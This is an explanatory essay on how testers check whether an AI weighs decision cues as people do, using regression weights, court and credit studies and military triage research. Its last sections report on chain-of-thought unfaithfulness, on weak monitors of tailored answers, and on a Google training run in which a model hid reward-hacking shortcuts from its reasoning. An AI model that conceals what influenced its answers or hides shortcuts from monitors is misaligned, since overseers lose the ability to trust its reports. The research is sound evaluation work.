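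Larger studies with newer models suggest the problem persists. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, adding a short cue, usually a single sentence, shifted choices by 12 to 18 points on average across three benchmarks. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models a choice between standard and premium versions of 100 everyday products. Before each question, they described the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a small treat, or as a practical matter. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a pleasure, and the average model did so more than twice as often. More capable models weren't reliably less sensitive to the description. The largest of three Gemma models responded about three times as strongly as the smallest.

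Some of these cues are relevant. A shopper who says she is replacing something and doesn't want to overpay has told the AI what she wants, and it should respond. The form of payment is a cleaner test. The shopper pays with either a gift card or money from a bank account and keeps whatever she doesn't spend, so the choice should matter little. Models still chose the premium version 36% more often with the gift card. In earlier experiments, people responded to similar changes, so an AI that matched them here would be copying a human quirk that the tester may not want.

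Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices changed for the same reason as people's. Theory and earlier human studies suggest that thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes people care less about price and more about quality. The researchers varied both and, for the ten models that allowed it, used regression to estimate how strongly each affected the choice. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. The rest matched people on one but not the other. The comparison is indirect because Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier research instead of asking people the same questions. Still, a tester who saw only that the models' choices moved in the human direction would have missed the difference in how they weighed price and quality.

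## Comparing how much weight the AI and the human give each piece of information

Matched pairs measure the effect of one cue at a time, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient weighs many cues together. To compare how the doctor and the AI do this, a tester can collect a few hundred decisions on varied cases from the doctor and from the AI, then use regression to find the weights that best reproduce each set of decisions. Psychologists call this policy capturing, where the "policy" is the regular way someone turns cues into decisions, whether or not they could describe it.

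### Brunswik's lens model

Policy capturing grew out of the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The lens model describes a judge who can't observe something directly and has to infer it from cues that are only loosely connected to it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of doctors who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each would survive. A researcher can relate what is on the slides both to the doctors' estimates and to the number of months the patients actually lived.

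That means fitting two regressions on the same cues. In the notation of *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, they are

$$Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_i = \sum_j \beta_{i,j} X_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the $X_j$ are the cues, $Y_e$ is the outcome and $Y_i$ is the person's judgement. The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ describe how each cue relates to the outcome, and the weights $\beta_{i,j}$ describe how much the person relies on it. The $\varepsilon$ terms are whatever the cues leave unexplained.

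To test an AI, the tester adds a third regression that predicts the AI's decisions. Comparing the human and AI weights shows whether the human and the AI rely on the same cues, and comparing either set with the outcome weights shows whether that reliance is justified. For example, football results would get some weight in a regression predicting the Louisiana judges' sentences, but presumably none in one predicting whether the young people reoffended.

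How much weight a piece of information gets depends on the question being asked as well as on who is judging. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, general practitioners in Ireland rated patients with chronic low back pain on how severe the case was and on the risk of future disability. Current pain and mobility counted for more in the severity ratings, and the patient's motivation counted for more in the ratings of future risk. So if a tester asks doctors how ill a patient is and asks the AI whether to admit her, their weights may differ even if they would weigh the information the same way when asked the same question.

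### Coding the cues and fitting the weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each case into numbers. A yes-or-no cue, such as taking blood thinners, becomes 1 or 0. A cue with several categories, such as type of housing, gets one column per category.
2. Put all the columns on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise the weight for age would depend on whether the tester recorded it in years or months.
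3. Get a decision on every case from the human and from the AI, neither of which sees the other's.
4. Fit the same regression to both sets of decisions.

For yes-or-no decisions the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{admit})}{1 - P(\text{admit})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k.$$

A weight of 0.7 means that raising the cue by one standard deviation roughly doubles the odds of admission. With many cues and few cases, the weights can vary a lot from one sample to the next. Ridge regression makes them more stable by adding a penalty for the sum of the squared weights, but it also shrinks them all towards zero.

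The tester now has a list of human weights, $h$, and a list of AI weights, $a$. Cosine similarity reduces the comparison to one number:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_j h_j a_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the two lists of weights have the same proportions, −1 if they have the same proportions but every sign is reversed, and 0 if they have no overall relation.

Most of the work is in step 1. Whoever codes the cases should not know how they were decided, because people who write a document to justify a decision tend to stress the facts that support it.

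### Ten models and the European Court of Human Rights

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used this method on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, using a codebook drawn from the court's case law. The cues fall into nine families, including delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal.

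Ten language models then received a structured profile of each case and decided whether there had been a violation. Weller and Barkett fitted ridge logistic regressions to the court's decisions and to each model's, and computed the cosine similarity between the court's coefficients and each model's. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the court at 0.844, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast at 0.842 and GPT-5.4 at 0.824. Qwen 3.6 Plus (0.750), Gemma 4 (0.710) and Minimax M2.7 (0.592) came next. Mistral Large (0.083), DeepSeek-v3.2 (0.062) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.057) were near zero, and GPT-5.4-nano scored −0.211. Neither a model's price nor its scores on general benchmarks predicted its similarity to the court.

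GPT-5.4-mini came first, but it also coded the cases, which may have given it an advantage. Grok did practically as well without coding them, so the effect is probably small, but it would be better to have people or an unrelated model do the coding.

A score below zero means that, on balance, the cues that pushed the court towards finding a violation pushed the model away from finding one. This can happen even when a model has picked up the relevant information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

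Laubrock also tested a cue whose correct weight is known. If a model learns that a larger share of the texts came from an AI, probability theory requires the log-odds of its estimate to shift by exactly the change in the prior log-odds. Models that had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, shifted by less than this, while most post-trained models shifted by more. Few cues in real decisions have a weight that can be derived this way, so testers usually have to compare the AI with people or with outcomes.

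In the court study, models whose weights were closer to the court's tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong (0.85) across 30 points, one for each of the ten models under each of three sets of instructions, but the points aren't independent because each model appears three times. Some of the correlation also comes from the method, since Weller and Barkett measured accuracy against the same court decisions they used to estimate the court's weights. A model that copied those weights would be bound to do fairly well.

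The second set of instructions included how the court weighs the cues, describing those with large weights as strong indicators and those with small weights as weak ones. The table covers the five models for which the paper reports the change.

| Model | Similarity without guidance | With the court's weights stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
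| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |

Only the gains in the first three rows were statistically significant. The best models had little room to improve. For GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku, describing the court's habits closed most of the gap, so these models evidently could use the cues roughly as the court does but didn't by default.

The third set of instructions showed each model how its weights had differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This was less dependable. Claude Haiku gained 0.755, but Grok, which had been near the top, fell by 0.346.

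### When the human weights are a bad target

Weller and Barkett repeated the exercise on the German Credit Dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 consumer loans, each described by 20 cues. The cues include the size and length of the loan and the applicant's credit history, employment, age, sex and whether they are a foreign worker. They tested five models and analysed 600 of the loans, half with a good credit rating and half with a bad one.

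| Model | Similarity without guidance | With the bank's weights stated | Accuracy without guidance | Share rated good without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 0.117 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 0.207 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 0.076 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | −0.056 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

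Similarity stayed near zero, and accuracy was close to that of a coin toss. Yet a regression could predict each model's decisions very well from the cues alone, so each model had a consistent policy that differed from the bank's. The policies also varied widely between models. DeepSeek turned down nearly everyone and GPT-5.4-mini approved two-thirds, but their accuracies were within about four percentage points of each other.

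Weller and Barkett calculated the share of total weight that each decision-maker gave each cue. In the bank's policy, the cue that combines sex and marital status had a share of 0.16, and foreign-worker status had 0.13. These are protected attributes, which anti-discrimination law restricts lenders from using, and they counted about as much as housing (0.16) or time in a job (0.17).

When Weller and Barkett stated the bank's weights, the models gave more weight to the ordinary financial cues but not to the protected attributes. The average share rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for the state of the applicant's checking account, from 0.06 to 0.18 for the length of the loan, and from 0.08 to 0.16 for its size. The share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, for instance from 0.15 to 0.03 in Claude Haiku, and stayed the same in Grok. The average share for sex and marital status went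 from 0.08 to 0.07.

Part of that fall could be arithmetic. If the shares add up to 1, the rise in the three financial cues would roughly halve all the others. Claude Haiku's reliance on foreign-worker status fell further than that, to a fifth of its earlier level, but DeepSeek's fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. It is safer to conclude that no model moved towards the bank on this cue, even after learning how the bank used it.

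Weller and Barkett think the models may have resisted because they had learned that sex and nationality shouldn't decide who gets a loan. They also point out that the models may be bad at adopting any unfamiliar policy, or at this task in general. A tester could separate these explanations by giving the protected cue a neutral name, such as "category B", and keeping its stated weight. A model that objects to discrimination should then take up the cue, while a model that can't follow the policy still won't. (Real lenders have sometimes hidden discrimination behind neutral labels, so a model that falls for this has a different problem.)

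Weller and Barkett treat the dataset's ratings as the bank's decisions, but a corrected version that the statistician Ulrike Grömping published in 2019 describes them as a record of whether borrowers kept to their contracts. If that is right, the weights show what predicted repayment among people who had already received a loan, and may be weak evidence of how loan officers thought.

On either reading, a similarity of 1 would be a bad result, because the AI would be treating applicants differently by sex and nationality to the same extent as in the old data. The measurement can still be useful as an audit, since it shows how much a system relies on each protected attribute. If the tester wants a target for the AI to match, they have to remove the influence of those attributes from it. Fitting the regression with each attribute included and then setting its weight to zero largely does this.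 Deleting the column before fitting is the wrong method, because if foreign workers rent their homes more often than other applicants, the regression will shift some of the missing weight onto housing, and the target will penalise renters in place of foreign workers.

### A high score with a cue missing

A high similarity can hide the failure that the whole test is meant to catch. Suppose a regression on the doctors' decisions gives weights of 0.6 for low haemoglobin, 0.6 for a fast pulse and 0.5 for blood thinners. The AI's weights are 0.7, 0.7 and 0. Then

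$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0}{\sqrt{0.97}\,\sqrt{0.98}} = \frac{0.84}{0.975} \approx 0.86.$$

That is higher than any of the ten models scored on the court cases without guidance, and the AI ignores blood thinners completely.

The problem gets worse as the list of cues gets longer. If an AI copies every human weight except one, which it sets to zero, the cosine is $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$, where $s$ is the missing weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared human weights. Dropping one of ten equally important cues gives a cosine of 0.95, and dropping one of 45 gives 0.99.

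*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares the average ratings of people and models across 20 combinations of conditions using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which has the same formula as the cosine. As a check, the study also scored artificial baselines. One that gave a rating of 3.5 in every condition scored about 0.96, and another that removed the effect of the conditions from the human ratings scored about 0.98. These scores are high because the ratings are all positive, so any two sets of them point in broadly the same direction. Regression weights are less prone to this because they can be negative, but a tester should still calculate the score that an AI would get if it ignored the important cues.

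Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights and the constant $\beta_0$, which sets how readily the person or AI says yes. A doctor who admits 86% of patients and an AI that admits 10% can therefore have a similarity of 1. Estimating the weights also requires decisions that vary. In the credit study, after Grok learned that it had been approving fewer applicants than the bank, it rated 99.5% of them as good, which left almost no variation for a regression to explain.

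For these reasons, the cosine is best read as a summary, after the individual weights. For each cue that matters to people, the tester can set a tolerance in advance, for example that the AI's weight must have the same sign as the human weight and be at least half as large. The AI in the example would fail on blood thinners whatever its cosine.

### What the regression leaves out

A regression can only assign weight to cues that somebody coded, but it often predicts human judgement well anyway. For the Irish general practitioners, the cues explained on average 78% of the variation in severity ratings and 71% for future risk. The court's decisions were harder to predict. The regression had an AUC of only 0.714, meaning it ranked a case with a violation above one without about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even if the AI's weights matched the court's estimated weights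 perfectly, much of what the court did would remain unexplained.

The lens model equation gives a way to look at the part left over. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* states it for a judge and an outcome, but the algebra also holds if we replace the outcome with an AI's ratings of the same cases:

$$r = G\,R_h R_a + C\sqrt{1 - R_h^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_a^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the human's and the AI's ratings. $R_h$ measures how well a regression on the cues predicts the human's ratings, and $R_a$ measures the same for the AI's. $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predicted ratings, and $C$ is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions.

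Suppose a doctor has $R_h = 0.88$, about the level of the Irish severity ratings, and an AI has $R_a = 0.95$. If they weigh the coded cues identically, $G = 1$ and the first term is 0.84. If the observed correlation $r$ is 0.88, $C$ is about 0.3, so both are responding to something that nobody coded or combining the coded cues in the same unmodelled way. If $r$ is 0.84, $C$ is zero. The doctor's unexplained decisions may then reflect inconsistency or private information, and the test for missing information can help tell these apart.

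The regression above adds up the cues one by one, so it can't fully describe interactions between them. In the earlier example, the AI admits patients who take blood thinners or have low haemoglobin. Either cue is enough, and no pair of fixed weights fully describes that rule. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which interactions usually accounted for only a small part of the variation in human judgements. But an interaction that matters for one patient in fifty will account for little of the variation, so testers should add a term for any combination that the doctors say is important.

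Correlated cues can also hide differences in weighting. If pulse and blood pressure always changed together, a judge who used only pulse would make the same decisions as one who used only blood pressure. Their true weights would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. Ridge regression would split the weight evenly and estimate (0.5, 0.5) for both, with a similarity of 1. Real cues are rarely that closely correlated, but the stronger the correlation in the cases, the less reliable the estimated weights are.

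Policy-capturing studies often avoid this problem by using invented cases. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* describes the usual approach with doctors, in which researchers systematically vary several cues across a series of short written cases. If the cues vary independently, researchers can separate their effects. But this also produces some odd patients, such as one with a racing pulse and nothing else wrong, and doctors may not judge these cases as they would real ones.

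The same protocol warns that a regression can predict a doctor's judgements accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking. Weller and Barkett go too far when they describe the fitted weights as the function that the model actually implements, since they accept elsewhere that the weights leave out uncoded cues and interactions. If a weight looks suspicious, comparing a matched pair of cases can show whether the cue affects the decision.

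### How similar people are to each other

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two doctors would be. The natural test is to fit weights to each doctor separately, compare every pair of doctors, and see whether the AI differs from them more than they differ from each other. This comparison also allows for noise in the estimates. Suppose two doctors have identical policies, but sampling error adds noise to each list of weights, and the noise has a quarter of the squared length of the real weights. The doctors' estimated similarity will be around 0.8 (1/1.25), so the AI shouldn't be expected to score higher.

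The court study has no such comparison, because it treats the court as a single decision-maker. A partial substitute would be to split the 1,000 cases at random, fit the court's weights on each half and compare the two lists. If the two lists matched at only 0.85, the three best models would be about as close to the court as any model could get.

He and colleagues developed a test of this kind for labels. They start with a group of people who have labelled the same items, and measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

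$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. They then swap the AI for one person at a time and recalculate. If the AI is as good a member of the group as the people it replaces, alpha should barely change.

Their statistical test rightly requires evidence that the AI and the human are similar. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, so a study too small to find one looks like a success. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is larger than the tolerance, and the AI passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. The AI passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a set of fact-checked political statements (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact data couldn't show that the AI was close enough to the human, but this doesn't prove that it was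 different.

Testers could do the same with weights in place of labels, but each doctor would have to judge many cases for testers to estimate that doctor's weights. This is realistic for eight or ten cues but not for 45.

Comparing the AI's similarity to doctors with the doctors' similarity to each other can fail to show that the AI ignores a cue. Suppose two doctors give haemoglobin, pulse and blood thinners the weights (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is only 0.74 because they disagree about haemoglobin and pulse. An AI with weights (0.7, 0.7, 0) has a higher similarity of 0.79 to each doctor, even though it ignores blood thinners, the one cue on which they agree. Comparing the AI's weight for each cue with the range of human weights would catch this, because both doctors give blood thinners a weight of 0.5 and the AI gives them 0.

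### Military medics and decisions without a right answer

The US defence research agency DARPA has tried a related approach for value context. Its In the Moment programme studies triage, where a medic with several casualties must choose whom to treat first. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes these as decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no correct answer exists. The programme therefore can't score the AI on accuracy, so it measures how closely the AI's priorities match a particular person's.

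McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe people by four attributes:

- Merit focus: how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far they prioritise patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety: how far they put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
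- Search or stay: how far they prefer looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have.

Each attribute is close to what this field calls the weight of a cue. For example, someone with a high affiliation focus gives a lot of weight to a patient's unit.

Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, show how one of the programme's systems works. In an example case, a medic must choose between a soldier from their own unit with serious internal injuries and an enemy with a deep thigh wound, under orders to treat both sides neutrally. Choosing the soldier scores 100 for favouring one's own group, and choosing the enemy scores 10. The language model doesn't pick a patient. It estimates these scores for each option, and a simple rule then selects the option closest to the target, so a target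 of 90 leads to the soldier. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the alignment score over a set of cases is

$$1 - |\,\text{average score of the AI's choices} - \text{target}\,|.$$

An AI can match a human's average decision without weighing the same information. Suppose a medic treats the soldier first when the injuries are equally serious and the enemy first when the enemy's injuries are worse, and each situation occurs half the time. An AI that decides by coin toss would have the same average and an alignment score of about 1, even though it ignores the injuries.

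Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a richer score in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, one that compares the full distribution of a person's choices with the AI's. They found that single-number targets compressed the scores into a narrow range, often 0.3 to 0.5, even for systems built to match perfectly. The richer score would detect an AI that matched a middling average by always choosing a middling option. The coin-tossing AI would still pass, because its choices have the same distribution as the medic's even though it makes them for the wrong patients.

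The programme's main question is whether people trust a system that shares their priorities. McVay and colleagues assessed military medical staff on the attributes, then showed them decisions by three kinds of AI: one set to a target close to their own profile, one set to a distant target, and a baseline with no target. Among 64 participants, alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 for single attributes (63 people) and 0.23 for several attributes at once. When choosing between the aligned system and the baseline, participants who delegated picked the aligned system 85% of the time.

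Those figures can differ so much because a mild preference can decide a forced choice nearly every time. A correlation of 0.22 means alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The figure may be lower for ordinary systems, since the participants saw the closest and most distant targets available.

In an earlier study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. After redesigning the scenarios, they found a link for one of two attributes, how much someone prioritises saving the most lives. They found one for the other, patients' later quality of life, only after rescoring the same data with a new method. Trying several scoring methods makes it easier to find a link by chance, so the later result with different attributes is more convincing than the rescored one.

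Even if the link is real, it wouldn't show that the AI takes in the context its users rely on. Cohn and colleagues' participants saw only the decisions, not how the system had reached them, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had made them. Hiding this information is good practice because it stops opinions about AI from affecting the ratings. But it also means that an AI that never received a patient's vital signs would earn the same trust as one that had read them carefully, as long as their choices agreed on the cases shown.

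People can also trust a decision-maker without knowing what it ought to consider. A pilot study by Shortland, Cohn and colleagues measured trust in simulated triage among 263 civilians, chosen because they had no medical training. Trusting a system can also be sensible when its priorities differ from the person's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that handing over a particular kind of decision to a significantly misaligned system can be the best choice if the system is more accurate or can do things the person can't.

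People may even trust an AI more because it gives a piece of information the same improper weight they do. A medic who favours their own unit may prefer an AI that does the same, although their orders are to treat both sides neutrally. As with the bank's use of nationality, someone has to decide whether the weight is legitimate before counting the match as a success.

A more direct test would show medics two systems with the same priorities, one of which doesn't receive an important fact, such as that a casualty's breathing has got worse in the last five minutes. The decision would depend on that fact in half the cases. If the medics trusted both systems equally on the other half, and lost confidence in one only when they saw the cases where the fact mattered, their trust would depend on which cases the tester chose to show them.

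## Using the AI's stated reasoning and internal states as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor could read it to see whether the model considered the patient's blood thinners. Written reasoning can reveal a cue that nobody thought of, even in a single case, while matched pairs and regressions can only test cues that somebody has listed. But the reasoning is evidence about the decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what affected the answer, and models often leave out things that did.

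### Planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it

Researchers measure this by planting a cue themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. They then read the reasoning to see whether the model mentioned the hint:

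$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

This is a matched pair with the extra step of reading the model's reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations were plausible but never mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic summarised the work in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

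Newer models vary widely in how often they disclose hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six types of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models disclosed 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that made an answer look like the model's own earlier choice.

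These percentages depend on how the cases are classified and which text the tester reads. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on the opinion hints two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. In a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A doctor who sees only the recommendation and a short explanation may therefore miss most of the acknowledgements in the reasoning.

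Most of this research uses hints that a model shouldn't follow, but a tester also wants to know whether the model used the good reasons. Models may disclose those much less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a model's reasoning never mentions blood thinners, that is therefore only weak evidence that it ignored them. Mentioning a fact doesn't prove the model used it either, since a model can identify a fact correctly without it influencing the decision.

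### Disclosure depends on where the cue is

In these experiments the hint was usually part of the user's message. A hospital's AI would more likely find the blood thinner by looking up the patient's record. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the location of a cue makes a difference. Each cue revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, before the model answered a question like how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a model receives material it has looked up. The text either summarised the preference or provided raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model could infer it.

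All 15 models disclosed more when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more when it was summarised than when they had to infer it from raw material. Disclosure meant stating that the answer was being tailored, so a passing mention of the preference didn't count. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Disclosure was therefore lowest for raw material that came from a tool, the condition most like a drug list in a medical record.

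When 11 of the models were given only the cue and asked which way it pointed, each answered correctly more than 80% of the time, so failure to understand the cues doesn't explain this.

In some of the silent cases, though, the cue may not have influenced the answer, so the model had nothing to disclose. Between 43% and 58% of answers took the side the cue favoured, depending on the condition, and with only two sides an answer can easily match by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm stance without the cue, but a model may take a firm stance on one run and not on another by chance. Coincidences would also make up a larger share of the matches where the cue had less effect, which could exaggerate the gap between message and tool.

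Asking models for better reporting did not reliably fix the problem. Instructing them to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning made little difference.

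The study also measured how much seeing the reasoning, and not just the answer, helps a monitor detect tailoring. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read each transcript and rated how far the answer had been tailored to a preference. With the reasoning included, this monitor's AUC was only 0.71 to 0.73. Including the reasoning raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition, so the reasoning did contain some useful information, but most of what either monitor could detect was already visible in the answer.

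### Faithfulness as information flow

The hint experiment only covers influences that someone thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general account. The prompt $P$ can affect the answer $A$ through the written reasoning $C$, or it can affect the answer directly. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that the information takes the first route. They divide this into three properties:

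- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains what the answer needs. Someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty, $H(A \mid C)$, is low.
- Necessity: the answer depends on the reasoning. If someone alters the reasoning, the answer changes.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt tells a reader almost nothing more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.

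The third is a statement of conditional independence, like the test for private information, but it conditions on the written reasoning instead of the AI's inputs. Suppose a model writes the same paragraph about haemoglobin and pulse for two equally sized groups of patients, one taking blood thinners and the other not. It then admits 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. Given the paragraph alone, the uncertainty about admission is 0.72 bits. Knowing whether a patient takes the drug lowers it to 0.61 bits on average, so $I(P; A \mid C)$ is 0.11 bits. The drug is therefore influencing the decision in a way that the model's paragraph doesn't mention.

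Measuring this in a real model requires access to its internal workings. One method blocks the network's access to the prompt while it produces the answer, and measures how much the answer changes. Another calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models that had disclosed hints at very different rates, 89.4% and 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models correctly, but one of the necessity measures reversed them. This is a modest check, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

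All three properties in this account can also hold perfectly when the model's written reasoning omits a cue that influenced its decision. Suppose the model calls a patient's haemoglobin "worrying" when she takes a blood thinner, but calls the same value "slightly low" when she doesn't, and its answer follows from that description. The drug then affects the decision through the wording, even though the reasoning never mentions it. A matched pair would expose this, since both the wording and the decision would change with the drug.

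### When the model needs its reasoning

Some researchers think the hint results are too pessimistic, because a model can follow a simple hint without needing to write anything about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this argument in an August 2025 study, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The study used clues complicated enough that models had to work through them to get the answer, and the models nearly always did so in their written reasoning. A monitor looking for elaborate plans may therefore be able to rely on the written reasoning, even if the model omits small influences.

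Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning steps are necessary for its answers on easy and hard tasks. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several written steps, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it.

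| Questions | Model's accuracy before any edit | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had received numerical errors and the others verbal ones, so the comparison did not separate task difficulty from error type. A further experiment did. Verbal errors in school mathematics led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, and numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to be the main cause.

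The table may not show how much a model relies on its own steps when nobody interferes. On a hard question, a model may follow a planted error because it can't tell that the step is wrong. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, planted no errors. They restarted small Qwen models many times from each point in the models' own reasoning and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. Easier sets of problems had fewer responses in which any step made a real difference, which supports the link between difficulty and reliance on reasoning steps.

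But they also found that a reader can't easily tell which steps matter. In one geometry problem, the model made two similar suggestions to check for a mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far from perfectly.

The counter-view helps less with testing context than it might seem to, because most cues take only a single easy step to use, such as noticing that a patient takes blood thinners and leaning towards admission. A model may need to write out a long calculation or a complicated plan, but it rarely needs to write down one fact to use it. The range of tasks that require written steps may also shrink. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets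 a model operate outside the usual sequential reasoning, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

If a model's written reasoning leaves out important considerations, a developer might reward the model for writing them down. An accident at Google shows the risk of training on written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning.

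During training, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned, which would be about a fourfold increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

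The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the amount of wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the change in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

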